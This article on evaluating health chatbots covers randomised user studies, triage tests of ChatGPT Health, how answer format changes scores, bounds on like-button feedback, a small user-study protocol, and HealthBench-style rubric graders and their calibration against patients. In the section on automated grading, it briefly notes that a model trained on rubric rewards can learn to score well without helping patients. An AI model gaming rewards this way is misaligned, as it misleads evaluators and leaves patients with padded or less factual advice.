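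If a chatbot asks better questions, people should leave out less of the information it needs. Physicians who read the transcripts can't tell whether people also choose better among its suggestions. Newer models also still make mistakes when no users are involved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing and lung problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

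The objection about acted scenarios is harder to settle, because acting could bias the results in either direction. Real patients might do better than participants who have only a written paragraph, because they can check whether the pain is worse after a meal and have more reason to persist with a confusing answer. They might do worse because they must put their symptoms into words themselves, perhaps while frightened or in pain, whereas participants were given a description. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and people might need a chatbot more for rare ones.

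Some researchers have since randomised real patients' access to chatbots. *Directional AI Advice* first assigned 117 doctors to a group whose patients might get a chatbot and 62 to a group whose patients would not. It then randomised chatbot access among the first group's patients, which gave 5,838 completed visits with access and 5,828 without. The 6,010 visits to the other doctors let the researchers check whether doctors who see chatbot users also start treating their other patients differently. The researchers took prescriptions and later visits from medical records rather than relying on patients' memories.

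*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions designed to help people prepare for an appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians judged those conversations more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about equally safe. Including both users' and clinicians' judgements is a strength, but the survey came straight after the conversation, so it measured how prepared people felt, not how the appointment went.

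### The test of ChatGPT Health

Unlike the Oxford study, the widely reported *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a current product without users. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The study began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the forerunner of Health in ChatGPT. Clinicians wrote 30 cases, each with and without findings such as test results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms up or down. This produced 960 prompts, each in a new conversation.

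ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It was not allowed to ask questions first. For half the written cases, three physicians agreed that only one level was right:

| Right level | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
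| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The headline that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies comes from the 33 wrong answers in the last row, all of which recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses cover only two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Combining the two sets would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. The rate depends largely on which cases are chosen, so neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

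Comparisons within the same case are more informative. When two levels of urgency were acceptable, 13% of recommendations shifted with a remark from a friend or relative, compared with 3% without one. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the danger. A lay rater who saw only one version could not have noticed this inconsistency.

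OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of Ramaswamy and colleagues' test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers had already argued that a system that fails with clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information that ordinary people supply. But ordinary people can also answer a chatbot's questions, and the test didn't let it ask any.

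### How the answer format changes the score

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 original cases in four formats to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. A doctor checked that the versions rewritten in a patient's words kept the original facts and urgency.

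| Case wording and answer format | All cases: acceptable level | Four emergency cases: too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergency figures vary threefold even though the facts of each case stay the same, and the free-text answers help explain why. For a person with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the person couldn't check. The graders had to score the main recommendation, so they scored this advice as C. Sixty per cent of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

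A doctor who reviewed 23 answers, mostly difficult ones, rated 20 as safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department. This further weakens the 52% figure, but it is the opinion of one doctor, who is also an author of the critique.

Free text sometimes scores higher than multiple choice. With a different description of an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Because each format produced new answers, the researchers can't tell how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. Evaluators should therefore test at least two formats and record conditional advice as a plan instead of reducing it to one letter.

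Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so the chatbot can ask questions before giving advice. For the knee question, the researchers would write that the woman takes lisinopril and a diuretic, but give the chatbot this information only if it asks about medicines. This test would avoid the odd behaviour of simulated patients and cost little, but it wouldn't show whether a real person would answer the question or follow the advice.

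### A chatbot that asks for context first

While developing a chatbot called Wayfinding AI, Google researchers studied how people respond to such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, they interviewed 33 people in three rounds as they used chatbots for their own health questions. Each interview lasted an hour.

In the first round, ten people tried one version that answered at once and another that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first, partly because it felt more like talking to a doctor. The second round had 11 people and used the longer answers that people tended to skim. Only one participant directly answered the chatbot's questions, and others thought the questions were rhetorical. In the third round, with 12 people, the researchers put the answer in a separate column so that the questions stood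 out. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column.

They then compared the finished Wayfinding AI with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built on. All 130 participants used both chatbots for a question of their own, for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. When people asked about the cause of symptoms, conversations averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini. For other questions, the number of turns did not clearly differ.

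Participants were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI on five of six qualities, including helpfulness, understanding of their goal and efficiency, but not on ease of use. When they compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, relevant questions, tailoring and understanding of their goal. They showed no clear preference on efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which chatbot they would use for a future topic. People may appreciate being asked about their situation but not want to answer such questions every time.

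The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and a chatbot could ask excellent questions about someone's chest pain but still reach the wrong conclusion. It also didn't test what participants understood or track what they did, and the researchers told them not to treat the information as advice or act on it. The chatbots differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the better ratings can't be attributed to the questions alone.

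The Oxford study used invented scenarios, which come with a right answer but require participants to pretend. Google's participants asked their own questions, so somebody has to work out afterwards what a good answer would have been. They shared 119 conversations with Wayfinding AI and 112 with Gemini. Clinicians could rate these for accuracy and harm, though they would know only what each person had chosen to type.

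### What a like button leaves out

Once a chatbot is in use, the easiest feedback to collect is a like or dislike under each answer. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) reports this feedback for ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany. Each used GPT-4o and the German guideline for one disease. Thirteen centres and several patient organisations publicised the chatbots, which gave 6,291 answers in 1,534 sessions between September 2025 and January 2026.

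Users rated 2,671 of the answers, or 42.5%. They liked 2,481 of these, or 92.9%, and disliked 190. Nobody knows what users thought of the other 3,620. The true share of liked answers must lie between two extremes:

- If users disliked every unrated answer, the share is 2,481 / 6,291, or 39.4%.
- If they liked every unrated answer, it is (2,481 + 3,620) / 6,291, or 97.0%.

These bounds assume nothing about why people didn't rate some answers. They are 57.5 percentage points apart, which equals the share of unrated answers. Adding more users would narrow the range only if people rated a larger share of answers.

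An evaluator can narrow the range by making an assumption and stating it. If u is the share of unrated answers that users would have liked, then:

true share liked = 0.394 + 0.575 × u

If users would have liked 70% of the unrated answers, the share of all answers they liked is about 80%. That share falls below half only if they would have liked less than about 18% of the unrated answers, which seems unlikely. So it is reasonable to believe that users liked most answers, but not that they liked 93% of them.

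The missing ratings probably aren't random. Ratings were more common in longer sessions, and someone who gets a useless first answer may leave without rating it. People who are satisfied may also see no reason to click. Sessions had no user accounts, so one patient could supply dozens of likes. In an optional survey completed by 602 users, 84% said the answers were easy to understand, but only 67% found them trustworthy. The lower trust figure suggests that people can like an answer without trusting it. It doesn't prove that the likes were inflated, because the survey had its own volunteers and asked different questions.

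Likes are also weak evidence that an answer is correct. One chatbot relied on an outdated guideline and wrote that no JAK inhibitors, a class of drugs, were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. A well-informed user commented that two of these drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved. Wilhelmi and colleagues don't report whether users disliked incorrect answers more often, although any service that stores both ratings and conversations could check this. They also had no data on patients' health or behaviour afterwards.

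The best way to reduce the uncertainty is to choose some conversations at random and ask those users for a rating more insistently, for example before they close the window. If 80% respond and 85% of them like the answer, then between 68% and 88% of all the users sampled like it, which is much more informative than several thousand voluntary clicks.

Companies can also monitor conversations without asking users anything. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the rate of health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate. A fall from 10% to 2.9% would matter far more than one from 0.1% to 0.029%. The rate also doesn't measure what people did with the answers.

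### A protocol for a small user study

A small team can use about 180 participants and a few scenarios to test the steps that ratings don't measure. For questions about medicines, it makes sense to recruit people over 60 who take at least one regular prescription, including some who have never used a chatbot.

Each participant is randomly assigned a situation and writes their own messages to the chatbot. In the knee scenario, they read that they are 72 and have a sore knee, and see a photograph of a kitchen table with boxes of ibuprofen, lisinopril and a diuretic among the shopping. They have to decide what to do about the pain and what to type. The instructions shouldn't hint that the other tablets matter. Six scenarios would be better than one. Two should be safe to manage at home, two should need a pharmacist or doctor, and two should be emergencies, so that a chatbot that always urges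 caution doesn't score well.

Half the participants use the chatbot. The other half, the comparison group, use whatever they normally would, apart from chatbots. The researchers should record the pages the comparison group visits, because search engines may now show AI-written summaries. A third group of about 90 additional people could read the prepared answer from an ordinary rating study. If they make safe plans and the chatbot users don't, the problem is probably the conversation.

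**Comprehension questions.** Participants close the chatbot or web page and answer in their own words:

1. What did you learn about taking ibuprofen in this situation?
2. Does anything about this person make it riskier? If so, what and why?
3. What would make you get help sooner?

Two coders who don't know which group each participant was in score the replies against a list that clinicians wrote beforehand. For example, the reply "It said to be careful" would not count as understanding the kidney warning.

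**Intended action.** Before and after using their source, participants write what they would do next and when. Asking twice shows whether the chatbot made the plan better or worse. Participants rate helpfulness and trust after writing the second plan, so that the rating items don't influence their plans. Coders then assign each plan to a category from a fixed list, recording any conditions, such as "go to hospital if I stop passing urine". *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) sorted a chatbot's recommendations into ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. A study of medicines would also need options such as "take it for two weeks" and "ask a pharmacist before taking any". Clinicians decide in advance which plans are safe for each scenario.

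With 90 people per group, the study has 80% power to detect a rise in safe plans from 50% to 70%, by the formula used earlier. It can't establish a small benefit. Each group has only 15 people per scenario, so results for a single scenario are useful only for deciding what to test next.

The transcripts can show where people go wrong. Suppose a team ran a larger follow-up with the knee scenario alone and 90 people used the chatbot. In these invented results, each row counts only people from the row above:

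| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Used the chatbot | 90 |
| Mentioned the other medicines, at first or when asked | 60 |
| Received the kidney warning | 54 |
| Could explain the warning | 40 |
| Planned to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen | 36 |

The most common failure is that people never mentioned the medicines (30 people), so the developer should first make the chatbot ask about them. The next most common is that people received the warning but couldn't explain it (14 people), so the warning should be worded more clearly. The average helpfulness score wouldn't show either problem. The evaluator should also report how many people with unsafe plans rated the chatbot very or extremely helpful.

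**Follow-up.** Participants can then use the same source for a current health question of their own, so that researchers can learn what people do. This requires ethics approval, and a clinician should read each conversation the same day and phone anyone at risk. About two weeks later, a researcher asks participants what they did, whether they spoke to a professional and whether that person gave different advice. The clinician can compare the participant's account with the conversation and, if the participant agrees, with the medical record.

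Tests may need to run longer for people with several appointments ahead. *More than Decision Support* (2026) studied 25 patients in China who expected to make several visits within a month. They joined through social media and online communities and rated their skill with AI at 5.8 out of 7 on average, so their experience may differ from that of hesitant first-time users. Recruiting through pharmacies would reach a wider group.

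Some participants won't reply, but we can bound the result as we did for the German likes. If 72 of 90 people respond and 54 of them took a safe action, the true share for all 90 is between 60% (if none of the 18 who didn't respond took a safe action) and 80% (if all 18 did).

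## Using automated graders in place of patients

Developers use automated graders in place of patients because even a small user study takes weeks of recruiting, coding and follow-up, and chatbots change faster than that. OpenAI, for example, gave free ChatGPT users one new model in March 2026 and another in May. A developer who wants to know whether last week's change made the answers worse can't wait for a user study.

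### From a list of criteria to a score

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI created it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, an adaptation of the test for Japan, describe how the scoring works:

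1. Physicians read a conversation that ends with a message from the user. They list what a reply should and shouldn't contain, and give each criterion points. Criteria for errors and dangers have negative points.
2. The chatbot being tested writes a reply.
3. A second model, the grader, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion "met" or "not met". It repeats this for every criterion.
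4. A program works out the score for that conversation:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

5. The chatbot's overall score is the average across conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

Some HealthBench criteria apply to more than one conversation. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.45 criteria per conversation, so one run through HealthBench requires about 57,000 judgements of whether an answer meets a criterion. A physician who needed 30 seconds for each would spend about 475 hours grading one version of one chatbot.

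By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI. The company names only physicians, not patients, as the people who write and review its criteria, so a criterion about clear communication reflects what a physician expects a patient to understand.

### A high score for a dangerous answer

Suppose a clinician writes five criteria for the woman with the sore knee. The first answer to score is the misleading one from the first section, which called two weeks of ibuprofen reasonable. The second is new:

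> No. Taken with lisinopril and a diuretic, ibuprofen can damage your kidneys. Take naproxen instead, rest the knee and use an ice pack. See a doctor if the knee becomes hot or swollen.

| Invented criterion | Points | Misleading answer | Naproxen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly whether she can take ibuprofen for two weeks | +6 | Met | Met |
| Suggests a way to ease the pain without medicines | +5 | Met | Met |
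| Says when a doctor should check the knee | +5 | Met | Met |
| Warns that ibuprofen and her other medicines can harm the kidneys | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends more than 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 16/23 = 70% | 23/23 = 100% |

The misleading answer loses points for the missing kidney warning but offsets the loss with sensible advice about ice packs. To avoid this problem, an evaluator can report the safety criteria separately and count any answer that fails one as unsafe, whatever its total score.

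The second answer is harder to grade correctly. It gets full marks because no criterion mentions naproxen, an NSAID that carries the same danger to her kidneys as ibuprofen. A criterion that deducts 8 points for recommending another NSAID would cut the score to 65%, but the clinician would have to anticipate that mistake and every other one a chatbot might make.

Farrow and colleagues tested how often errors go undetected in this way. An OpenAI model, o3, answered 500 HealthBench questions, and another model added a single error to copies of the answers, which were otherwise unchanged. The researchers scored the originals and the copies on the same criteria. The most common result was a tie. HealthBench reached only 0.599 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the original always scores higher.

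Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors and judged, in 80% of their reviews, that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors that affected the scores least. In the paper's opening example, an answer with a hundredfold dose error gets the same score as the safe answer.

Ties were still the most common result with two other models as graders. Farrow and colleagues had more success when they checked each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this check flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified the originals. Planted errors may differ from the ones chatbots make on their own, so these figures don't show how many real errors HealthBench misses.

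### How well graders agree with people

OpenAI checked its original grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' judgements of whether replies met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and the grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the grader matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

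The published measure of agreement between the grader and physicians is macro F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 combines the share of the grader's verdicts that matched the physicians' with the share of the physicians' verdicts that the grader matched. Macro F1 averages the two F1 scores, so a grader can't do well by simply favouring the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always replied "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, well above that but well short of the maximum of 1.

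This check covers only 34 criteria, each used in many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria belong to a single conversation. It is also weakest where individual treatment questions tend to be difficult. The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times higher when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but didn't change when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. If physicians can't agree on what to do about a missing medicine list, for example, a grader has no firm standard to match.

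Newer graders do better. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader setups with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria. The best, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.8-27B, had an F1 of 0.85, while two physicians working separately had an F1 of 0.76 with each other. The comparison favours the grader, because it was scored against verdicts the researchers had settled after discussion. Its score for a single conversation was still off by 14 percentage points on average. Many of those errors cancel out over hundreds of conversations, so a grader is much better at comparing two chatbots than at judging one answer.

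Agreement between automated graders is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer criteria made model graders agree more with each other but not with humans. Models may share weaknesses, so a second grader can easily repeat the first one's mistake.

### What developers' scores measure

Developers now mostly publish scores for HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It tests models on clinicians' consultations, documentation and medical research. At its launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 without it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Answers by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own models on it, but published the data so that others can check.

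The software company Vellum reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% by September 2026. These scores are adjusted for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. They do not measure how well a chatbot answers patients.

OpenAI's claims of June 2026 about GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, are closer to that question. The company said the model performed about as well as its more expensive Thinking models on a group of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. Reviewing physicians also rated its answers higher than physicians' own in the comparison of 3,500 responses described earlier, on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and "health decision helpfulness". These ratings are better evidence than an automated score because people judged the answers, but those people were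 physicians, so the helpfulness rating is their estimate of what would help a patient.

Hisada and colleagues' test uses 79 conversations with patients and other members of the public, so its scores are more relevant here, but they aren't comparable with scores on the original HealthBench.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Context awareness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 61.0% | 66.4% |
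| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.3% | 65.9% | 55.7% | 69.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57.4% | 65.4% | 67.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 49.8% | 57.7% | 51.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.0% | 59.4% | 38.3% | 74.9% |

The model with the best overall score has the worst score for communication. Only 75 of the roughly 1,000 criteria are about communication, compared with 743 about accuracy and completeness, so communication hardly affects the total. That weighting is reasonable for a clinician, but a patient might well choose a different one, since readability and clarity were both associated with higher satisfaction among the caregivers in Huang's study.

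Criteria can also be wrong. More than a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected were already in the original HealthBench. The criteria for one conversation awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medicine. Other criteria were right for only one country. Claude Opus 5.5 told a user with chest pain to phone 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 51% on translated criteria that required Brazil's emergency numbers, and 84% on the adapted criteria.

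### Ranking answers to hospital patients' questions

A simpler kind of automated evaluation compares each answer with one written by a clinician. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) tested this in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, using 100 questions that people had posted online about a hospital stay. They matched each question with an excerpt from a different patient's hospital record that suited it. Twenty-eight AI systems answered every question in under 75 words, giving 2,800 answers.

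Three medical students rated each answer on whether it answered the question, used the record properly and used sound general knowledge. The researchers then ranked the 28 systems by these ratings and by various automatic measures, none of which used a language model as a judge. Most of the measures compared texts. For example, ROUGE-1 counts the words that an answer shares with the clinician's answer, and BERTScore estimates how similar the two are in meaning. Others checked whether the answer cited the right sentences from the record.

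To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

BERTScore came closest to the students' ranking on whether answers addressed the question, with a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for ROUGE-1. A tau of 0.56 means that the two rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. This is accurate enough to weed out bad systems but too rough to choose between two good ones, although Soni and Demner-Fushman call it a close match.

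The result depended heavily on the comparison text. When the measures compared answers with the hospital record instead of the clinician's answer, several tended to rank the systems in the wrong order, with a tau as low as −0.40. This makes sense because the students gave low ratings to answers that repeated the record without addressing the question.

Human ratings may also take less work than they seem to. Rankings based on one student's rating per answer and on all three ratings had a tau of 0.96. The single rating was one of the three, which inflates the agreement, but one quick human rating per answer probably still orders systems better than BERTScore does.

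No patients rated the answers, and their ratings might have differed. For example, someone whose 88-year-old mother had been in hospital asked whether her antibiotics were necessary. A clinician restated this as "Why was she given antibiotics during her hospital stay?" One of the top-rated answers explained that she had pneumonia and improved with treatment, which implied that the antibiotics were necessary but didn't say so. The person who asked might have rated it lower on intent fulfilment.

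### What automated grading is good for

The best argument for graders is that developers can use them repeatedly. In the September figures, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6%, about four points below the older Fable 5. With a grader, a developer can see a drop like that before release and look for the cause, whereas a panel might find it months later or never. Graders can also score thousands of questions, including some about rare conditions, while most panels see a few hundred at most.

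Automated graders are also fairly consistent. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If a grader always misses the naproxen, repeating the test would only make the wrong result look more certain.

*Health-SCORE* uses scores from such criteria as rewards to train a model, then sensibly tests the model on separate criteria written by physicians. Training with these rewards carries a further risk, because a model can learn to score well without helping patients more. If every mention of when to see a doctor earns points, a model may add that paragraph to every answer, even when the patient doesn't need it. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which training of this kind made answers more complete but less factual. OpenAI says that it trains its models specifically for health conversations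 and that physicians' feedback becomes criteria for its tests. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to results on questions and criteria that the developer has never seen.

Automated grading works best for quickly checking whether a new version of a chatbot has become worse on something the criteria already cover. It is a weak basis for claims about patients. Similarly, simulated patients in the Oxford study failed to predict how real users would do.

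### Calibrating a grader against patients

A grader that agrees with physicians may still disagree with patients. To find out, an evaluator needs patients' ratings of the same answers:

1. Write the grader's instructions and adjust them on a practice set of questions. Use the same items for intent fulfilment and perceived helpfulness that the patients will see.
2. From the answers that the grader will score, draw 150 to general information questions and 150 to individual treatment questions at random. None should come from the practice set.
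3. Have about ten patient raters score each answer. That makes 3,000 ratings, which 150 patients could supply by rating 20 answers each.
4. Give the grader exactly what the patients saw, including any medical record.
5. Compare the grader with the patients separately for the two kinds of question.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, similarly checked its grader on 82,500 held-out decisions and compared it with two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and one more senior. A patient study could likewise compare older with younger patients, or people who take several medicines with people who take none.

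The two kinds of question need separate results because a pooled result can hide a failure on one of them. If nine in ten questions are general, a grader can do very well overall and still be useless for judging answers to questions like the one from the woman with the sore knee.

The evaluator can then use the patients' ratings to correct the grader's average for each kind of question:

corrected average = grader's average for all answers + (patients' average − grader's average) for the answers that both scored

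The 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(d²/n + g²/N)

n is the number of answers that both the patients and the grader scored, and N is the number that the grader scored. g is the standard deviation of the grader's scores, and d is the standard deviation of the gap between the grader's score and the patients' average score for the same answer. In this invented example, n is 150 and N is 2,000 for each kind of question, g is 0.7, and the patients' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.9.

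| Helpfulness from 1 to 5 | General information | Individual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's average (all answers, and the 150) | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Patients' average (the 150) | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Corrected average | 4.2 ± 0.09 | 3.5 ± 0.13 |
| Patients' ratings alone | 4.2 ± 0.14 | 3.5 ± 0.14 |

The grader gives answers to general and individual questions almost the same scores, but patients don't. For general questions, the grader is worth using because it makes the 150 answers rated by patients as informative as about 420 would be without it. For individual questions, it makes them only as informative as about 180, so the evaluator would do better to spend the money on more patients. These estimates assume that no small group of patients supplied most of the ratings.

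A grader can get the average score right and still misjudge individual answers, so the evaluator should also count how many of the answers that patients found unhelpful got a low score from the grader. A useful standard is how well one patient's scores match the average of the other nine. If the grader's scores match less well than that, it can't replace even one patient for picking out answers to repair.

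The correction applies only to the chatbots whose answers the patients rated. A new model may write in a style that the grader scores higher than patients would, particularly if the developer trained it on the grader's scores. Before relying on the old correction, the evaluator should have patients rate perhaps 50 of the new model's answers of each kind.

A grader trained to predict patients' ratings will also repeat their mistakes. Patients would probably give the misleading ibuprofen answer a high score, so the grader probably would too. Safety therefore needs its own criteria and a separate check by clinicians. The evaluator can test those criteria as Farrow and colleagues did, by adding known dangers, such as the naproxen advice, to 50 sound answers and counting how many scores fall.
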